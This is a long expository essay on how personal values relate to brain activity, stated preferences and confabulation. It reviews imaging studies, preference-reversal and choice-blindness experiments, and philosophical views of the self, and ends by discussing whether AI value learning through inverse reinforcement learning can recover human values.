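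Brosch and colleagues suggest that such differences in the reward system may even determine people's values. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the scan, so their choices during the scan could have influenced the values they reported. Someone who had just refused dozens of chances to help a charity might have rated wealth as more important, or kindness as less important, than she would have before the scan.

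A later study avoided this problem by measuring values about three months before the scan. Brosch, Stussi and colleagues (2018) showed 36 students possible consequences of climate change, which they dated to either around 2030 or around 2080. They scored each student's values with the formula

V = (T − E) / (T + E)

where *T* is the average rating of self-transcendence items and *E* the average rating of self-enhancement items. If Ruth averaged 6 and 3, her score would be 3/9, or about 0.33.

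Students with high scores worried about equally about near and distant events, while those with low scores worried slightly more about near ones (5.34 against 5.08 on an eight-point scale). Only students with high scores showed more activity in the front part of the vmPFC for distant events than for near ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these students imagined the distant future more fully. But the scores ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so hardly anyone in the study put self-enhancement first. The study therefore compared students who valued concern for others much more than self-enhancement with students who valued the two about equally.

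Chuang and colleagues studied hedonism and security in 40 people who accepted or rejected gambles for points. One gamble offered a 71% chance of winning 48 points and a 29% chance of losing 48. As the chance of losing rose, people who valued hedonism more showed stronger responses in the striatum and parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. Their behaviour differed less clearly. Hedonism did not affect how often people accepted gambles overall, only how the odds and stakes together influenced their choices, and that effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.039).

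All three studies relate differences in values to responses during some other task. Brosch and Sander describe an experiment designed to find activity related to values themselves. Participants rated how important they found behaviours such as "respecting traditions", and how much they liked activities such as "playing tennis". Liking engaged the vmPFC and other regions associated with subjective value. Importance engaged the dorsal striatum and a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is often active when people think about themselves.

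This would make sense if values are part of how people see themselves. But judging a value's importance may involve more self-reflection than judging whether one likes tennis, in which case the result may not show how the brain handles values at other times. When Brosch and Sander wrote their review in 2013, no other imaging study had linked personal values to this region, and they called for a replication.

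Other researchers have looked for values in the brain's anatomy. *A Hedonism Hub in the Human Brain* argues that the same relations among values appear in more than 70 nations, so they may express motives that evolution has preserved. Those motives should leave traces in brain structure. But people everywhere have to balance their own interests against other people's, and this could produce similar relations among values without shared anatomy specific to them.

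### Values people refused to sell

Berns and colleagues tested whether people treat their most important values as rules or as very large amounts of utility. While in a brain scanner, 32 people read statements one at a time, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". They then chose between each statement and its opposite, for 62 pairs. Another 11 people did the task outside the scanner.

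After the scan, the researchers offered to buy participants' answers. For each answer, participants could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. As in the snack auctions, a random offer, this time set by rolling dice, determined whether the sale went ahead. Participants then signed a document listing their answers, with the opposite statement in place of each one they had sold. The researchers counted a value as sacred if the participant refused to sell it. On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale.

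Signing didn't commit anyone to do anything, so the auction tested whether people would sign something they rejected. The financial incentive was also small. Participants were paid the average across all the items, so selling one answer for $50 would have added only about 80 cents. Berns and colleagues reply that few people named prices near $100, which suggests that a higher limit wouldn't have led them to sell much more.

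The brain analysis covered 31 people during the part of the scan in which they only read the statements. For sacred values, activity was higher in the left temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (VLPFC), on the lower side of the frontal lobe. Two parietal areas were more active for values that people were willing to sell. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) showed no significant difference.

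Earlier studies had linked the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) to judgements of right and wrong, and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (VLPFC) to retrieving rules from memory. Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than weighing costs and benefits. The VLPFC result remained after they excluded statements about illegal acts, and controlling for statement length made little difference.

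### From an active region to a mental process

Reasoning backwards from an active region to a mental process is unsafe, because most regions take part in several processes. Suppose the VLPFC becomes active in 80% of tasks that involve retrieving rules and 40% of tasks that don't, and that rule retrieval seemed as likely as not before the scan. The chance that an active VLPFC reflects rule retrieval is then

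(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The scan has raised the probability from a half to two-thirds, which is useful but a long way from proof.

The regions in this study have other known roles. Berns and colleagues note that the TPJ helps people work out what others believe and that researchers have long associated the VLPFC with language. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* links the vmPFC to thinking about oneself and to assigning value.

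To check their interpretation, Berns and colleagues asked participants months later whether each choice had been about right and wrong or costs and benefits. The TPJ had been more active during choices that people described as about right and wrong. But people gave that reason for 73% of their sacred values and only 28% of the others, so this check compared many of the same statements as the main analysis. The TPJ could have been responding to what the statements were about, such as killing or soft drinks.

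The lack of a difference in the OFC is also weak evidence against valuation, because the main comparison combined the statements people had chosen with the opposites they had rejected. A region's activity might rise by 10 units when Ruth reads a statement she cherishes and fall by 10 when she reads its opposite. For Pepsi and Coke, the changes might be 1 and −1. Both pairs average zero, so the comparison would miss a region that tracked value perfectly.

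The later study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate had partly different results. Participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values, averaging 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. The inferior frontal gyrus, which makes up much of the VLPFC, was less active for sacred values than for other values, the reverse of what Berns and colleagues had found. Parietal activity was also lower for sacred values, as in the earlier study. But this was not a direct replication, because rating one's willingness to die is very different from reading a statement.

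In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) instead conclude from a literature review that moral and other values have largely overlapping representations in the brain, including in the vmPFC and ventral striatum, although they accept that people resist trading moral values for money. In one study they cite, Mormon participants' reports of feeling the holy spirit were associated with activity in both regions.

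These conclusions may be compatible. Decety and colleagues describe a theory in which the brain can value an action as well as its consequences. Ruth might avoid lying because it is wrong or because it would hurt someone. If the brain values honest acts in themselves, it could use the reward system to enforce a rule. But overlap in a scan doesn't prove that the same neurons are involved, as the decoding studies of snacks and consumer goods showed.

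More recent studies have mostly examined particular judgements and choices. The meta-analysis *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* found that moral decisions involve a widely distributed network, including the TPJ, vmPFC and OFC. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied honesty more directly in *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, tracking people's mouse movements as they made repeated moral choices for rewards. When people are torn, the cursor tends to swerve towards the option they don't choose. Activity in the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain's midline, varied with the size of the swerve.

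A brain signal of conflict could show that Ruth found a lie hard to tell, but not that she values honesty, since she might have been afraid of getting caught. A decoder of honesty would also have to pass the transfer test.

### How many people does a study need?

Studies that compare people with different values face another problem, the need for very large samples. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examines studies that look across the brain for links between its structure or activity and differences in people's cognition or psychiatric symptoms. The conclusion in its title also applies to studies of personal values, because the statistics are the same.

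Suppose the true correlation between a value and a brain measure is 0.1. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a single test at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. If researchers test many places in the brain and use a threshold of 0.001 to limit false alarms, they would need about 1,700. With 19 people, the chance of detecting it in a single test is only about 7%. Only correlations stronger than 0.46 would count as significant in a study that small, so any correlation it detected would look more than four times as strong as the true one.

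Measurement error makes this worse. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* points out that functional MRI often gives different results when researchers scan the same people again. If the true correlation is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.75 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the brain measure, the expected observed correlation is 0.3 × √(0.75 × 0.4), or about 0.16. Researchers would then need about 290 people instead of 85 to detect it.

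This is a serious problem for the studies of self-interest, climate change and gambling, which had between 19 and 40 participants. The two by Brosch's group reduced the risk of false alarms by choosing regions in advance, but their estimates are still imprecise because the samples were small. Berns and colleagues' main result is less affected, because it compares each person's responses to different statements. But their claim that the VLPFC difference was larger in people who belonged to more organisations depends on comparing people. They report an *R*² of 0.39 with a *p*-value of 0.032, but for 31 people that *p*-value fits a correlation of 0.39, which would explain only about 15% of the variation.

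Some researchers doubt that thousands of participants are always necessary. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many brain regions can work with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better design also helps. Both papers give reason to hope for better studies of values, but they don't make small studies reliable when their results haven't yet been replicated.

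### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, proposes that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language and are only loosely connected to innate rewards. He calls the proposal highly speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong, but he thinks the central idea is right.

On his account, the brain learns to predict what people say and do, and in doing so forms concepts such as honesty. A concept's place among the others depends on which ones it tends to appear with, so "honest" ends up near "good" and "trustworthy". The reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to the concepts, partly because parents and friends praise people who live up to them. Finally, the prefrontal cortex learns to plan with the concepts, as when Ruth asks herself what an honest person would do and lets the answer guide her.

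Innate rewards such as food mainly guide people's choices when people lack them. Once people have enough, their choices depend more on ideas about what one should do. Feelings about one concept can also spread to related ones. If Ruth's friends keep praising honesty and bluntness together, she may come to admire bluntness without anyone giving her a reason to. This spread of feelings could explain why people's values often conflict and why a conversation can change them.

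Berns and colleagues' finding in the VLPFC fits the proposal, since they interpret it as retrieval of knowledge stored as meanings. But their participants were reading sentences, which would engage language regions whether or not values are linguistic. Some moral responses also seem to come before language. Decety and colleagues describe a study in which the brain activity of infants aged 12 to 24 months distinguished helping from harming within 300 milliseconds. Telling the two apart doesn't require endorsing either, so this response isn't yet a value, and Millidge allows for innate dispositions. But the study does suggest that language can build on distinctions the brain already makes.

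Millidge's proposal also differs from Brosch and Sander's suggestion that a strong response to reward can come first and the stated value later. Researchers could test both ideas by following children for years. If Millidge is right, the concepts children hear and use should predict later changes in how they respond to honest and dishonest acts. If Brosch and Sander are right, early differences in children's responses to reward should predict which values they later claim.

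An experiment could test the spread of feeling more quickly. Researchers could repeatedly pair an unfamiliar trait with honesty for some people and with a neutral trait for others, without rewarding anyone. They could then measure whether the first group admired the unfamiliar trait more, and whether they acted on it when doing so cost them money. If only their ratings changed, the experiment would show that language can change what people say they value, but not that it can change what guides their actions.

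## Experiments on how people state and explain their preferences

Most of the brain studies of personal values began with a questionnaire, so they relied on people being able to say what they value. Psychologists have tested this ability by asking for the same preference in different ways, and by asking people to explain their choices when the experimenter knew more about the causes than they did.

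### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two pay almost the same:

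Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Riskier bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

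Nearly all the reversals went the same way, so carelessness can't explain them. In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In only 3.1% did a student choose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that no rate of random slips around a single preference would produce this pattern. The students also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

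In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real winnings of up to $8. They made each choice and named each price three times, and only the last answer counted. Six reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes.

Preferences like these could cost someone money. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student preferred a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points to an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. If he acted on those answers, he would buy the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 400, leaving him with no bet, as before, and 150 fewer points.

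The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six soon changed an answer, and three changed one only after hearing how the inconsistency could make them lose points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

The finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to discredit the result as it applied to economics, but they reproduced it. The size of the effect depends on the question. When students named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would accept for it, the predicted reversals fell to 27% of cases and the opposite kind rose to 13%.

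### Preferences built when someone asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. They need to take only 5 cents off $4 to reach the safer bet's average payoff, but about three-quarters off $16 to reach the riskier bet's. They usually stop too early, so someone who halved the $16 would ask for $8, which is too much. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the chances of winning directly. One student said of his own choices and prices that "they're two different models".

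Results like this led psychologists to the theory of constructed preference, which holds that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, rather than retrieving it from memory. If the students had already ranked the bets, their answers to both questions should have reflected that ranking. In a 1990 article on preference reversals, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of preferences to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third, who represents the theory of constructed preference, says that they are nothing until he calls them.

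The experiment is also compatible with the first umpire's view. The students might have had a lasting preference for the safer bet, which their choices revealed but which was distorted when they set prices. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this in 1990, when they traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet. For example, someone might say a bet was worth $6 to her, but choose $5 in cash over the bet. However, we can call her price the mistake only if we assume her choice shows what she really wants. Choices might be biased too, towards whichever option is more likely to pay something.

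This complicates brain research on subjective value, because many studies measured value with an auction similar to the one Lichtenstein and Slovic used in their experiment with real money. If prices and choices can disagree, a brain signal that follows people's bids might not follow their choices. The problem is probably smaller for snacks than for gambles, since nobody has to convert a probability into dollars to price a snack.

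Lichtenstein and Slovic also chose bets with nearly equal average payoffs, so small differences in method could change the result. If Ruth has picked pears over plums for years, she doesn't need a method to choose between them, and it would be surprising if she offered more for the plums. The evidence that people construct preferences is strongest for options that are hard to compare. Familiarity alone doesn't prevent reversals, since the casino patrons presumably knew something about gambling.

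### Explaining an action without knowing its cause

The student who described his "two different models" seems to have understood fairly well what he was doing. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such understanding is unusual, and that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers looked at four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

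Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Such an explanation is correct only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may not have been wrong. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last, they would often end up with the pair on the right. Their choice would then result from how they compared the stockings, and position would affect only the order. Johansson, Hall and colleagues point out another limit of such studies in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). The studies reveal a discrepancy across a group but can't show which individuals are mistaken, since some of the shoppers might have chosen the same pair wherever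 it lay.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because people cited it constantly but no experimental research programme had followed it up. The article's modest claim, that people can overlook what influenced them, is well supported. Its broader claim, that people have little or no introspective access to their higher-order thinking, is doubtful, since people who think aloud while solving a problem can often report their steps.

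The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found clearer cases of false explanation in split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of centre.

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not received the snow picture. Gazzaniga calls the process that produces such explanations the interpreter.

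The patient's story about the chicken shed was a confabulation. Gazzaniga reported similar cases, but only a few patients have had the operation, and their brains may have been unusual even before it. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could say whether an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. The hemispheres may therefore be less separate than the classic account implies, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from this patient about people with intact brains.

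### Swapped photographs

Johansson and colleagues used a card trick to create a similar gap between action and explanation in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly slid over the other photograph. Participants picked up the photograph they were given and explained why they had chosen it.

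Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those that participants said afterwards they had noticed. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but no more than 27% at the time, even when choosing between the less similar faces. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have spotted such a trick.

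Some of the explanations were certainly false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. Most reasons were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and real ones.

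Johansson and colleagues raise a radical interpretation, that confabulation is normal and people need special grounds to claim that an explanation is true. The similarity of the explanations doesn't establish this. With a photograph in front of them, participants may have taken "why did you choose her?" to mean "what is attractive about her?", which they could answer honestly about either face. Their answer would be a poor account of the original choice, but it wouldn't show that they had no reason for that choice.

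### Reversed opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

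The experimenters had glued a slip of paper over part of the form. When a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered new versions of some statements. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the participant's rating stayed the same, so it now expressed the opposite opinion. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that had been reversed.

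Participants noticed 44.4% of the reversals of general principles and 50.0% of the reversals on current issues, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Fifty-three percent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct the reversal, but they missed 31.4% of the reversals even when they had chosen either extreme of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than others.

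Results varied in experiments conducted before elections. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people they interviewed in person noticed 40% of the altered answers, and participants in a much larger online version corrected 45%.

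The Swedish researchers had seen voting intentions change, but Rieznik and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They altered people's answers, then told these people that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. No interviewee who supported a candidate switched sides. Online, 5% of people changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were unaltered, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some interviewees said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said that the survey had missed what mattered to them. A person can therefore defend an opinion she never held without giving up a commitment she cares about.

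### Noticing without saying so

People may also notice more swaps than they report. In the online Argentine experiment, participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they didn't correct the altered answers. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the idea by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between pictures on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. Pupils widened after the swaps whether or not participants mentioned them. Participants also failed to report some of the swaps they had noticed.

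Someone might stay silent about a swap because she thinks she pressed the wrong key, or because contradicting the experimenter seems rude. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier researchers claimed. This is plausible, but wider pupils show only that the brain registered a change, which could happen without the person's awareness. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps they never reported, during the experiment or afterwards. That experiment also asked people to guess which photograph others had rated more beautiful, so the choices didn't express their own preferences.

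How strongly someone holds a particular opinion seems to predict whether she will notice a reversal better than how relevant the topic is to her. The stronger opinions in the moral survey and the firmness of the Argentine voters support the idea that people notice when a choice matters to them. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that young people were no less prone to the effect when the choices were more relevant to them.

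### A week later

If participants were only being polite, they should return to their original opinions when they fill in a new questionnaire. For faces, any change seems to be brief. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that immediately after a swap, people liked the rejected face more than they had before, but the effect was gone a week later.

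Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found a longer-lasting effect for political opinions. They asked 140 people to rate their agreement with policy statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read their answers aloud, and the rest also gave reasons for them. All the participants answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

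Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers. When they accepted an alteration, they answered on the opposite side from their original answer in 73% of cases a few minutes later and in 41% a week later. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11% and 12%.

This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted alterations to opinions they were less confident about, which might have been more likely to change anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. On average, the altered answers moved further towards the opposite side than the unaltered ones did, by about 13 points after a few minutes and by a modest 5 points or so after a week.

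Among participants who accepted an altered answer, those who had given reasons shifted about 10 points further in the first follow-up than those who had only read their answers aloud. Strandberg and colleagues reproduced their findings with 232 more people. This is good evidence that explaining an opinion can strengthen it, even when the explanation began with a mistake. Politeness can't easily explain a shift that is still there a week later, but people might remember the false answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

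Older studies of whether choosing changes preferences had a statistical flaw that this random comparison avoids. In the standard test, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. *Does choice change preferences?* explains that this can happen even if preferences stay the same. Suppose Ruth gives two songs 6 out of 10, although she likes one slightly more. She will probably choose that one, revealing a preference she already had, and her second ratings may show the small difference that her first ratings missed.

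### No hidden depths

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater draws the much more general conclusion that there are no hidden beliefs, desires or values for introspection to find. He argues that the brain improvises each thought as needed, so quickly that people mistake the result for a report of something already there. He compares this to vision. We seem to see the whole scene in detail, but we take in only a little at a time, and the detail appears wherever we look.

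Chater discusses Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. It makes no sense to ask what her true motive was beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived and tried to explain herself would be interpreting her action, and that no inner fact would settle whether she was right.

He thinks each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, much as a judge relies on precedent, so people don't behave at random. On this view, Ruth tells the truth today partly because she has done so many times before, and each time strengthens the habit. If someone persuades her that she made a choice she didn't make, she gains a false precedent, which could explain why people sometimes keep the opinions that experimenters have given them.

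People correct about half of the reversed opinions, which seems to count against Chater, because someone with no stored opinion would have nothing to compare the false answer with. Chater can reply that they remembered the answer they had just given. But if Ruth's memories reliably lead her to oppose the surveillance of e-mail, it is natural to say she has held that view all along. So the dispute is partly about whether a lasting tendency to produce the same answer counts as having the opinion.

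His claim is harder to defend for bodily needs. The salt-deprived rats approached a lever that had only ever led to something disgusting, so all their past experience with it favored avoiding it. Their interest in salt came from a state of the body. People get thirsty in a similar way, without first interpreting themselves. Chater's thesis is more plausible for a complicated motive such as Anna's, or for a bet someone is seeing for the first time, than as an account of every kind of desire.

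### The self as the centre of a story

Dennett also compares people with fictional characters, but he leaves more room for facts about people. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, but it isn't a physical part of the chair. Dennett thinks a person's self is a similar abstraction, at the centre of the stories that she and other people tell about her.

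Conan Doyle never said whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder, so there is no fact about whether he did. There may likewise be no answer to whether Ruth values honesty more than loyalty if nothing she has done, said or felt bears on it. But what she tells people doesn't settle everything, just as people's beliefs about a chair don't change its centre of gravity, which depends on how its weight is distributed. If Ruth often lies, a story in which she never does will give bad predictions.

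The participants who explained their altered opinions partly fit this picture, since giving reasons helped make the opinions their own. But an experiment on a few policy questions is far from showing that people form their values by telling the story of their lives.

The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone has such a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects the claims that people naturally experience their lives as narratives and that they ought to. He distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who think of themselves as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, from "Episodic" people, who mostly don't. Strawson describes himself as Episodic. He remembers his past but has little sense that the self he is now was there, and he has no great interest in making his life into a story. He argues that people like him can be loyal friends and live good lives,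 and he warns that people who keep retelling their past may move further from the truth about it.

His evidence comes mainly from his own experience and from writers he considers Episodic, such as Montaigne, so it doesn't show how common such people are. But if he is right about even some of them, people don't need to see their lives as stories to have values. Ruth could care about honesty simply because lies repel her.

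Dennett can accept much of this, because the self he describes doesn't require people to think of their lives as stories. Strawson's words and actions, and other people's descriptions of him, could give him a centre of narrative gravity whether or not he takes any interest in it. Strawson's objection is stronger against philosophers such as Charles Taylor, who holds that we must understand our lives as narratives.

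### Invented reasons and invented values

People can invent an explanation for a choice that had a real cause. The split-brain patient had a good reason to point to the shovel, because his right hemisphere had received a picture of snow. Only his spoken explanation was wrong. Suppose Ruth returns extra change to a shopkeeper and says she did it to set a good example for her niece. If she also does this when her niece isn't there, her explanation is probably wrong, but she may well value honesty.

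By contrast, some of the students who priced the bets explained quite accurately how they had reached their answers. But they had used two methods that gave conflicting results, so there may have been no single preference behind those answers. We therefore can't tell whether values are real or invented by testing whether people confabulate or introspect accurately.

A constructed answer can also depend on something that lasts. Few people have memorised 17 × 24, but anyone who can multiply will get 408 each time. Similarly, Ruth might never have considered whether to tell an employer about a friend's mistake, and still reach a view that reflects how she has long felt about lying and loyalty. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, unaltered answers moved by only a point or two on average over a week. People's answers about values they refuse to sell also remained stable for months.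 Something in these people must have lasted, even if they worked out each answer afresh.

The student's answers need not have come from a single ranking, though. In all three trials in the transcript, he chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Both answers came from stable dispositions, yet they contradicted each other. Anyone who recorded only his choices, or only his prices, would have thought his preference was consistent.

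## Whether an AI could infer human values from behaviour or from the brain

An AI system could make the same mistake. Some researchers still hope that AI systems can learn what people value by observing them, and not only by training on their ratings. This approach, called value learning, assumes that people have values to be learned and that the observations are enough to reveal them.

### Turchin's case against "human values"

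Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, rejects the first assumption. He argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of people, not real objects. He says value learning needs a finite, stable set of facts that predicts a person's choices and is much simpler than a copy of her brain. These facts must also be separable from the rest of her mind and good enough to give to a machine. He thinks psychology offers little evidence that any of these conditions is met.

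Turchin draws his evidence about prediction from experiments on how situations affect behaviour. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a sermon passed a man lying in their path. About 10% of the students who were in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin also cites Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's estimate that the correlation between a person's traits or past conduct and her behaviour in a new situation is at most 0.3.

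A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a single act, but values are supposed to show over many acts. Suppose people's honesty correlates 0.3 with each of 25 acts, and the acts have nothing else in common. Its correlation with their average conduct across all 25 is then

0.3 × √25 / √(1 + 24 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

The hurried students may also have cared about not letting down the people waiting for them. In that case, the experiment shows a conflict between values, as Schwartz would expect.

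Values change over a lifetime, as Turchin says, but the values that people refused to sell hardly changed over several months. They may be stable enough for a system that keeps learning.

His point about separating values from the rest of the mind is harder to answer. If a man says he likes poetry, we don't know whether he writes it every day or occasionally reads his girlfriend's. Turchin thinks that anyone who filled in all such details would have to describe the man's whole brain. A description can still be useful without every detail, as Ruth's ranking of fruits was despite its exceptions. Turchin accepts this for purposes such as predicting which T-shirts will sell. He worries more about rare, momentous decisions for which past behaviour is a poor guide, such as how much the interests of possible future people should count.

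One commenter replied that an AI doesn't need a complete theory of values to know that almost nobody wants to be injured or to lose someone they love. Turchin answered that it would be hard to make a full and safe list of such preferences. Both points seem right, since an AI could recognise obvious preferences like these and still get less obvious ones wrong.

Turchin also claims that values could exist only if we could find a region of the brain that contained them as explicit rules. He says that a utility function a programmer writes into an agent is there whether or not anyone looks. But he thinks values are like a mountain with several summits, which we can describe as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look.

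This requirement is too strict. The small network trained on 16 sentences had no separate place for the information that dogs have fur, but it reliably gave the right answer. By the standard test, rats that stop pressing a lever for spoiled food are acting for a goal, although nobody has found a rule about pellets written in their brains. Turchin compares values to what a neural network absorbs from its training data, which no single neuron encodes. Such a network still has definite dispositions, however we divide them up when we describe them. His argument is a reason to doubt that people have a tidy list of values, but not a reason to doubt that they have values at all.

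### Cake, salad and the hidden planner

Even a utility function written by a programmer could be impossible to recover from behaviour. Researchers try to recover utility functions with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy and works out what reward function would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The observer posits these numbers, and they needn't match any signal in the brain.

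Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and turns it into a policy π, so that

π = *p*(*R*)

The planner contains all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy.

Suppose Ruth always picks cake over salad. At least three explanations fit.

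| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner chooses | Better lunch for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses rationally | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake |
| She dislikes cake and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Salad |
| Her choice ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless | Neither |

All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching Ruth for longer can't show which is right. Infinitely many other explanations predict them too, because the third planner would take cake whatever the rewards were. We could pair it with any reward function, including one on which Ruth strongly prefers salad.

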